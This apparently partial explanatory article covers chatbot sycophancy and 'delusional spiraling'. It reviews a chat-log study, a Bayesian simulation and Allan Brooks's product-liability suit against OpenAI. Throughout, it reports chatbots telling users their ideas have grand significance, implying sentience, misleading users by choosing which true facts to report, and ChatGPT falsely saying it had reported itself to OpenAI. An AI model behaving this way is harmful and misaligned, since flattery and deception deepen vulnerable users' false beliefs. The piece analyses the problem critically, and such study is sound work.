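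Experts agreed that GPT-5 was safer than its predecessor, according to Slashdot, but Lucie-Aimée Kaffee, a researcher at the AI company Hugging Face, wanted more. She thought a chatbot should remind users that it isn't conscious or a licensed therapist, and should refuse human attributes such as a name. Brooks had called his Lawrence. The Washington Post's *ChatGPT-5 hasn’t fully fixed its most concerning problem* reports that GPT-5 largely failed Kaffee's tests on the most sensitive topics. When her team told it they felt overwhelmed and needed it to listen, it produced 710 words of advice without suggesting they talk to another person. Whether every such reply needs a reminder about the chatbot's limits is debatable, but failing to mention other people is a weakness when the user may be withdrawing from them.

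Other researchers have had to simulate users because they lack the companies' data. A team at MIT Media Lab built more than 2,000 scenarios from 18 publicly reported cases and had an AI model sort the harms that appeared. Although simulations can show how a conversation might go wrong, they can't measure how often this happens with real users.

### Nineteen people's chat logs

The March 2026 study by Moore and colleagues uses real chat logs from 19 people who reported psychological harm, collected partly through a survey and partly through the Human Line Project. The logs contain 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations. After reading samples, the researchers defined 28 kinds of message, such as a user expressing suicidal thoughts or a chatbot claiming to be sentient. A Gemini model then labelled every message, and the researchers checked 560 of its labels by hand. Gemini matched the majority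 human judgment 77.9% of the time.

Nine of the 19 logs involved pseudoscientific theories, so spirals like Brooks's were common in this group. Chatbots told users that they or their ideas had grand significance in 37.5% of replies, and implied that the chatbots themselves were sentient in 21.2%. Users showed delusional thinking in 15.5% of their messages.

The overall rate of sycophancy is less certain. Moore and colleagues put it at more than 80% of chatbot messages in one part of their paper and more than 70% in another. Their definition also includes summarising what the user has just said, which accounts for 36.3% of replies. A good therapist might do this too, so the rate for grand significance is better evidence of harmful flattery.

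The labels also vary in quality. Gemini agreed with the researchers barely more often than chance would predict on whether a chatbot had misrepresented its abilities. That category would cover ChatGPT's false claim to have reported itself to OpenAI, so the study can't reliably show how common such claims are.

About 81% of the chats were with GPT-4o and 11.8% with GPT-5. The researchers found that GPT-5 still produced sycophantic and delusional messages, so the new model had not ended the problem. But they had too little data to say whether it was better or worse than GPT-4o. More data of the same kind wouldn't settle this, because the logs are self-selected, like the Project's cases, and the team excluded any that showed no delusions. A conversation in which GPT-5 quickly talked someone out of a false belief would not be included. A fair comparison would need similar users, or identical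 test conversations, for each model.

Conversations tended to last longer after a chatbot declared love or claimed to be sentient. When a message expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long. This could mean that such messages keep people talking, but people already attached to a chatbot may both invite them and stay longer. The study has ties to both sides of the dispute. Brooks and Brisson connected the researchers with participants, and OpenAI gave them a gift and free use of its models.

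### How true facts can feed a false belief

Chat logs can't show what would have happened if the chatbot had flattered less. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) examines that question with a mathematical model. The simulated user is an ideal Bayesian, meaning that she changes her confidence by exactly as much as she believes each piece of evidence warrants. She is choosing between two possibilities, such as vaccines being safe or dangerous, and starts with 50% confidence in each.

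In each round, the user states an opinion, and she is more likely to state a view the more confident she is in it. The chatbot privately samples two relevant facts and reports one. An impartial chatbot chooses at random, while a sycophantic one gives whichever report best supports what she just said, even if that means inventing one. She updates her belief on the assumption that the chatbot is impartial, and the next round begins.

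The researchers ran 10,000 conversations of up to 100 rounds at each level of sycophancy, and counted a conversation as a catastrophic spiral if the user became at least 99% sure of the false view. This almost never happened with an impartial chatbot, but it happened half the time with one that was sycophantic in every round. Even sycophancy in one round out of ten raised the rate significantly.

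Stopping the chatbot from inventing things isn't enough, because a sycophantic chatbot can still mislead users by choosing which true facts to report. Suppose a vaccine is safe, and each fact about it has a 60% chance of pointing to safety and a 40% chance of pointing to danger. An impartial chatbot reports a misleading fact 40% of the time. If a sycophantic chatbot has two facts to choose from, the chance that both point to safety is 0.6 × 0.6, or 36%. So if the user says she is worried, it can find a true but misleading fact the other 64% of the time.

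Each misleading fact multiplies her odds that the vaccine is dangerous by 1.5. One raises her belief from 50% to 60%, and two raise it to about 69%. Once misleading facts outnumber reassuring ones by 12, she is more than 99% sure that a safe vaccine is dangerous, even though everything the chatbot told her was true. If she had begun by saying that the vaccine was safe, the same chatbot could have supported her 84% of the time. Small early differences can therefore determine what she ends up believing.

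In the simulations, restricting the chatbot to true facts reduced spirals but didn't end them. The restriction would probably have helped Brooks more than the simulated user, because ChatGPT relied on fabrications, such as telling him that he had cracked an encryption key.

### Whether warnings would help

Brooks wants OpenAI to warn users, so the most relevant result concerns a user who knows that the chatbot may be sycophantic and estimates how often it flatters her while also judging the facts. Chandra and colleagues found that this knowledge made spirals much rarer at every level of sycophancy but didn't eliminate them. When between 10% and 50% of responses were sycophantic, spirals were still significantly more common than with an impartial chatbot. Above 50%, the flattery was easier to notice and the user stopped trusting the chatbot's responses.

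A company that reduces sycophancy only partway may therefore make it harder for a warned user to notice. She can recognize a chatbot that flatters constantly, but she may keep trusting one that flatters only now and then. Warning her and restricting the sycophantic chatbot to true facts didn't solve the problem either. For a warned user, the truthful chatbot caused more spirals than one that could invent things, probably because selective truth is harder to detect.

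Chandra and colleagues treat their user as an upper limit on how well real people could resist. That is reasonable for how she handles evidence, but in other ways she is worse off than most people. The chatbot is her only source, whereas Brooks could also consult Gemini, which eventually helped him stop. She also starts out thinking the false view is as likely as the true one. Few people would think it that likely that a recruiter could overturn mathematics in a week, and spirals are rarer in the model when the user starts with more confidence in the truth.

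On the other hand, a warning label would give a real user far less information than the simulated user has, since she understands exactly how a sycophantic chatbot chooses its replies and always allows for it. Real people who notice flattery don't always discount it, and some of the studies that Chandra and colleagues cite found users who accepted it or even liked it. Brooks noticed it too. During his spiral, he asked ChatGPT whether it realised what a "hype man" it had become, and it answered, "Guilty as charged, Captain." Milton writes that this briefly comforted him. A warning at that stage would have confirmed something Brooks already suspected. It might have had more effect before 6 May, when he had no theory to defend.

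## The lawsuit and where it stands

Brooks sued OpenAI in Los Angeles on 6 November 2025. His lawyers filed six related suits the same day, three in Los Angeles and three in San Francisco. They summarise all seven in a petition attached to the Superior Court of California's *Order Re* (2026). Four of the suits are over deaths. In the other three, including Brooks's, the plaintiffs are suing over harm to themselves. His is the only one whose summary mentions neither a death nor suicidal thoughts, so it comes closest to testing whether a company can be liable for a delusion alone.

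Brooks's lawyers work for the Social Media Victims Law Center and the Tech Justice Law Project, which both use product-liability law against technology companies. In October 2024 they sued Character.AI, whose chatbots play characters, in what they call the first US wrongful-death suit against an AI company.

The defendants are Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and three OpenAI companies: the nonprofit parent, the subsidiary that ran Brooks's subscription and the one that owns the technology. Brooks's lawyers allege that Altman personally rushed GPT-4o's launch and overruled safety staff. They will have to prove this, because running the company isn't enough to make him liable.

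### The five claims

Brooks makes two strict-liability claims, one for design defect (ChatGPT was unsafe because of how OpenAI designed it) and one for failure to warn (OpenAI didn't tell users of dangers it knew or should have known about). Strict-liability claims don't require him to prove that OpenAI was careless. He also makes both complaints as negligence claims, which do. Negligence law covers services as well as products, which could matter a great deal in this case.

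The failure-to-warn claim depends on when OpenAI knew of the danger. Tech Justice Law Project argues that OpenAI knew when it released GPT-4o in May 2024. The evidence that it knew by May 2025 is much stronger, because OpenAI had by then published its own account of the update that made GPT-4o more flattering.

The fifth claim is unfair competition, under a California law against unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The lawyers argue that ChatGPT in effect practised psychotherapy without a licence, using open-ended questions and shows of empathy to change Brooks's feelings and behaviour. This argument fits Brooks's case poorly, since he mostly wanted help with mathematics and codebreaking. They also argue, more simply, that OpenAI marketed GPT-4o as safe while knowing that its safeguards often failed. Brooks can point to a financial loss here, because he paid for a subscription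 that ChatGPT had urged him to buy so they could work "almost like lab partners".

Brooks's lawyers left text from another plaintiff's case in the amended complaint. It includes the name "Allan Madden" and the loss of a job and an apartment, although Brooks kept his job throughout the episode. This drafting error doesn't decide the merits of the case.

### Two tests for a defective design

In California a design is defective if it fails either of two tests, and Brooks's lawyers argue that GPT-4o fails both.

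Under the consumer-expectations test, a product is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when using it in an intended or foreseeable way. Asking a chatbot to explain pi is foreseeable. An ordinary user may expect some wrong answers, and ChatGPT displays a short notice that it can make mistakes. Few users would expect it to deny that it was role-playing and then help write to the National Security Agency about a codebreaking method that didn't exist. Brooks's lawyers make this argument less well, writing that a consumer wouldn't expect "detailed false instructions regarding finances", which are at most a small part of his story.

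California courts use this test only when jurors can judge a product's safety from everyday experience. OpenAI could argue that nobody has a settled expectation of how a language model should behave after two weeks of conversation.

The other test compares the design's risks with its benefits. Jurors weigh how serious and how likely the harm was against the cost and drawbacks of a safer design. If Brooks shows that the design caused his injury, OpenAI has to prove that the benefits outweighed the risks, a rule that is unusually favourable to plaintiffs.

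The relevant comparison is between the GPT-4o Brooks used and a version that flattered less, even though ChatGPT as a whole has obvious benefits and Brooks had used it happily for two years. OpenAI released a less sycophantic model three months later, which is good evidence that a safer design was possible. California allows plaintiffs to use a maker's later improvements as evidence in strict-liability cases, though not to prove negligence.

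The likelihood of harm is harder to prove. The lawyers call the risk "the highest possible" and list psychosis and suicide, but that describes how bad the harm can be and gives little evidence of how often it happens. OpenAI's estimate of how many users show signs of psychosis or mania doesn't establish the likelihood either.

### Memory, humanlike manner and flattery

The lawyers blame three design choices. OpenAI turned ChatGPT's memory on by default. It gave ChatGPT a humanlike manner, with phrases such as "I understand" and "I'm here for you". And it made the chatbot sycophantic, which the lawyers say was meant to win users' trust and keep them talking.

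The complaint wrongly defines memory as a model's tendency to reproduce its training data, rather than as a feature that saves facts about a user. It also treats ChatGPT's apology as a sign that OpenAI knew about Brooks's condition, though the details in the apology could have come from what he had typed.

Flattery is the best supported of the three because it is visible throughout the transcript. Whether OpenAI intended it is less clear, since the company's account of the April update suggests carelessness more than a plan. Brooks doesn't need to prove intent for strict liability. For punitive damages, which punish a defendant beyond compensating the plaintiff, he needs clear and convincing evidence of malice, oppression or fraud. Internal OpenAI documents could show whether that evidence exists.

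### The launch, the tests and the power to stop a chat

OpenAI launched GPT-4o on 13 May 2024, one day before Google was due to present a new version of Gemini. According to the amended complaint, Altman had moved the date forward, and OpenAI squeezed months of planned safety evaluation into a week. When safety staff asked for more time to look for ways the model could cause harm, Altman overruled them. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, and Jan Leike, who co-led a safety team, resigned within days of the launch.

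All of this happened a year before Brooks asked about pi, and his own lawyers say that updates changed ChatGPT in the meantime. The launch is therefore better evidence of OpenAI's priorities than of what went wrong in May 2025. The expansion of ChatGPT's memory in April 2025 is much more relevant to his case.

The lawyers' argument about testing is stronger. They infer from OpenAI's safety report on GPT-5 that the company had tested GPT-4o with single prompts, where a tester asked one harmful question and recorded the answer. GPT-4o scored 100% on refusing to give instructions for self-harm. OpenAI tested GPT-5 with multi-turn conversations, which are closer to how people use a chatbot.

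If 1% of a chatbot's replies were harmful, it would score 99% on a single-prompt test. Yet a user who received 200 replies would have about an 87% chance of getting at least one harmful one, assuming each reply is independent of the last. In a spiral the chance is probably higher, because one flattering reply makes the next more likely.

Longer tests might still have missed Brooks's problem, because the single-prompt tests were for banned content and praise for a theory of numbers isn't banned.

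The lawyers also argue that OpenAI could have stopped Brooks's chats, because ChatGPT already refuses some requests on copyright grounds, such as a request for the full text of Karen Hao's book *Empire of AI*. But refusing a request doesn't end a conversation, and a request for a book is far easier to recognise than a delusion that builds over weeks. The classifiers Adler used are better evidence for Brooks. They label the chatbot's replies, so OpenAI could have tried replacing a flagged reply with a less flattering one, without diagnosing Brooks or cutting him off.

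### What Brooks wants the court to order

Brooks is seeking compensation for his financial losses and suffering, punitive damages and the return of his subscription fees. He names no sum. He also wants the court to order OpenAI to:

- change ChatGPT's design so that users become less dependent on it
- alert emergency contacts when users express suicidal thoughts or delusional beliefs
- stop ChatGPT from giving false or misleading advice
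- display prominent warnings about psychological dependence
- stop marketing ChatGPT as a productivity tool without safety disclosures
- accept quarterly audits by an independent monitor
- disclose its internal safety tests every year

Under the unfair-competition claim, Brooks also asks OpenAI to delete models and training data built from users' conversations that it obtained without proper safeguards.

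The audits and yearly disclosure are the most practical of these, and they would make outsiders less reliant on figures that OpenAI chooses to publish. Nobody knows how to build a language model that never gives false advice, so a judge is unlikely to order one. The warnings are an odd choice for Brooks, because he wouldn't have learned from a notice about dependence that ChatGPT might invent a proof.

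Alerting emergency contacts about delusional beliefs would seriously intrude on users' privacy. OpenAI would have to screen private conversations, decide which beliefs were delusional and reveal them to somebody the user knows. A mistake could expose a novelist's notes or an unusual religious belief. OpenAI already faces privacy complaints. Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats* describes a proposed class action, filed in September 2026, in which two users accuse the company of letting outside firms review conversations without consent.

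Alerting Brooks's brother might have helped, since the brother already suspected mania. It might also have frightened Brooks, who by then believed a security agency was watching him. Asking users to opt in to such alerts would reduce the intrusion on privacy, but people who expect no trouble might not bother.

### OpenAI's defences

OpenAI has made its reported defences in other plaintiffs' cases, not against Brooks individually. Some of those cases are outside the coordinated proceeding. Brooks's lawyers predicted in their petition that OpenAI would use the same defences against everyone in the group.

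OpenAI's main argument in the coordinated cases is that ChatGPT is a service, which would take it outside strict product liability. National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) reports that OpenAI's filings call ChatGPT a software-based service and that California courts have ruled both ways on the question. The families reply that OpenAI made deliberate design choices that are product defects, such as putting emotional intimacy ahead of safety, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026).

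The plaintiffs can also cite the Character.AI case, in which a federal judge in Florida treated a chatbot as a product. National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) still calls it an open question whether chatbots are products, rightly, because that was an early ruling and California judges don't have to follow it. The Florida judge also distinguished defects in an app from the ideas it expresses. That distinction will be hard to apply to Brooks's case. Default memory is plainly a design feature, but when ChatGPT told him he was "not even remotely crazy", the harm came from both the words and the design that produced them.

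If OpenAI wins this argument, Brooks loses both strict-liability claims. He could still pursue negligence and unfair competition.

OpenAI also disputes causation. The best-known example is its answer to Matthew and Maria Raine, who are suing in one of the coordinated cases over the death of their 16-year-old son, Adam. OpenAI said that his misuse of ChatGPT had caused or contributed to the harm. In a Florida case outside the group, OpenAI argued that it couldn't have known what a mass shooter was planning and had no duty to give a warning that could have prevented the attack, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

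Neither argument fits Brooks's case well. He was an adult asking about mathematics, and OpenAI had publicly discussed the danger of flattery days earlier. OpenAI would do better to argue that cannabis, lack of sleep or a personal vulnerability caused the episode. His lawyers say that the design was a "substantial factor", and in California a substantial factor doesn't have to be the only cause. Brooks's case is strongest on the damage to his reputation, because ChatGPT helped write the letters that embarrassed him, whatever had made him willing to send them. If jurors think he was partly to blame, they can reduce his damages without rejecting his claim.

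OpenAI has relied on its terms of use in the Raine case, and Brooks's lawyers challenge those terms in advance. The terms send disputes to private arbitration instead of court and cap OpenAI's liability at $100 or the amount the user paid, whichever is greater. The lawyers say that new users see only a faint line of text above a large black "Continue" button, and that both this method of getting consent and the terms themselves are unfair. California courts look for both kinds of unfairness before refusing to enforce a contract on this ground. But the lawyers describe the sign-up screen as it was in October 2025, and Brooks started using ChatGPT in 2023, so they will need to show what he saw.

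Free speech is another possible defence. In the Florida ruling, the judge declined to treat a chatbot's output as speech at that stage. Tech Justice Law (formerly Tech Justice Law Project) reads the ruling more broadly, as a finding that the output isn't protected speech because no human intended to express anything by it. OpenAI could also invoke Section 230, a federal law that protects websites from liability for what other people post. The plaintiffs could simply answer that ChatGPT generated the harmful replies itself.

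### The coordinated proceeding

In November 2025 Brooks and the other six plaintiffs asked the California courts to put their cases and the Raines' before one judge. In a coordinated proceeding, that judge handles the shared evidence and legal questions, but each plaintiff keeps a separate claim and may have a separate trial. The lawyers estimated that preparing the eight cases would require questioning at least 20 company employees, 15 experts and 25 other witnesses under oath. Without coordination, many of them might have had to testify several times.

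Judge Stephen Murphy granted the request on 3 February 2026 and coordinated twelve cases in San Francisco as the "ChatGPT Product Liability Cases", JCCP 5431. Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026) counts thirteen, probably because the lawyers had listed another case that Murphy left out for lack of proper notice.

OpenAI supported coordination, but two plaintiffs, Matthew Raine and First County Bank, opposed it. Murphy doesn't give their reasons in the order, but the Raines had sued ten weeks before Brooks and may not have wanted to wait for newer cases.

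Murphy also paused all twelve cases until the court assigned a trial judge. Brooks's case had been open for less than three months. The pause blocked further challenges to the complaints, which helps explain why there are no reports of OpenAI offering a defence specific to his case.

By August the trial judge was Ethan Schulman. MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026) reports that he appointed four lead lawyers for the plaintiffs, a liaison lawyer and a six-member steering committee, and warned that he would restructure the team if its members didn't cooperate. Microsoft is now also a defendant in the coordinated litigation, although Brooks didn't name it in his amended complaint.

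In October, Tech Justice Law (2026) announced three more suits that it expected to join the group. In one, Charbel Habib, a father in Lebanon, is suing over the death of his 15-year-old son. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* tells the son's story. By 1 December the group had grown to 33 lawsuits, according to Focal News. Brooks can share evidence and costs with the other plaintiffs, but he may have to wait longer, especially if the lawyers choose cases involving deaths for the first trials.

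A federal court could reach some of the same questions sooner. In April 2026, Judge Richard Seeborg refused to dismiss or pause a suit over a man who killed his mother and then himself, because the state cases wouldn't resolve all of its claims (Daily Journal, *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted*, 2026). State governments have also sued. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes suits that eight attorneys general announced on 14 October, and Law360's *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims* covers another, by Texas.

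Brooks's own case has moved little. His lawyers at Tech Justice Law have a page about it, *Brooks v. OpenAI, Inc., OpenAI Holdings, LLC, and Samuel Altman*, and its only update is the coordination in February. As of early December 2026, his case had no known trial date, and no court was reported to have ruled in the coordinated cases on whether ChatGPT is a product.
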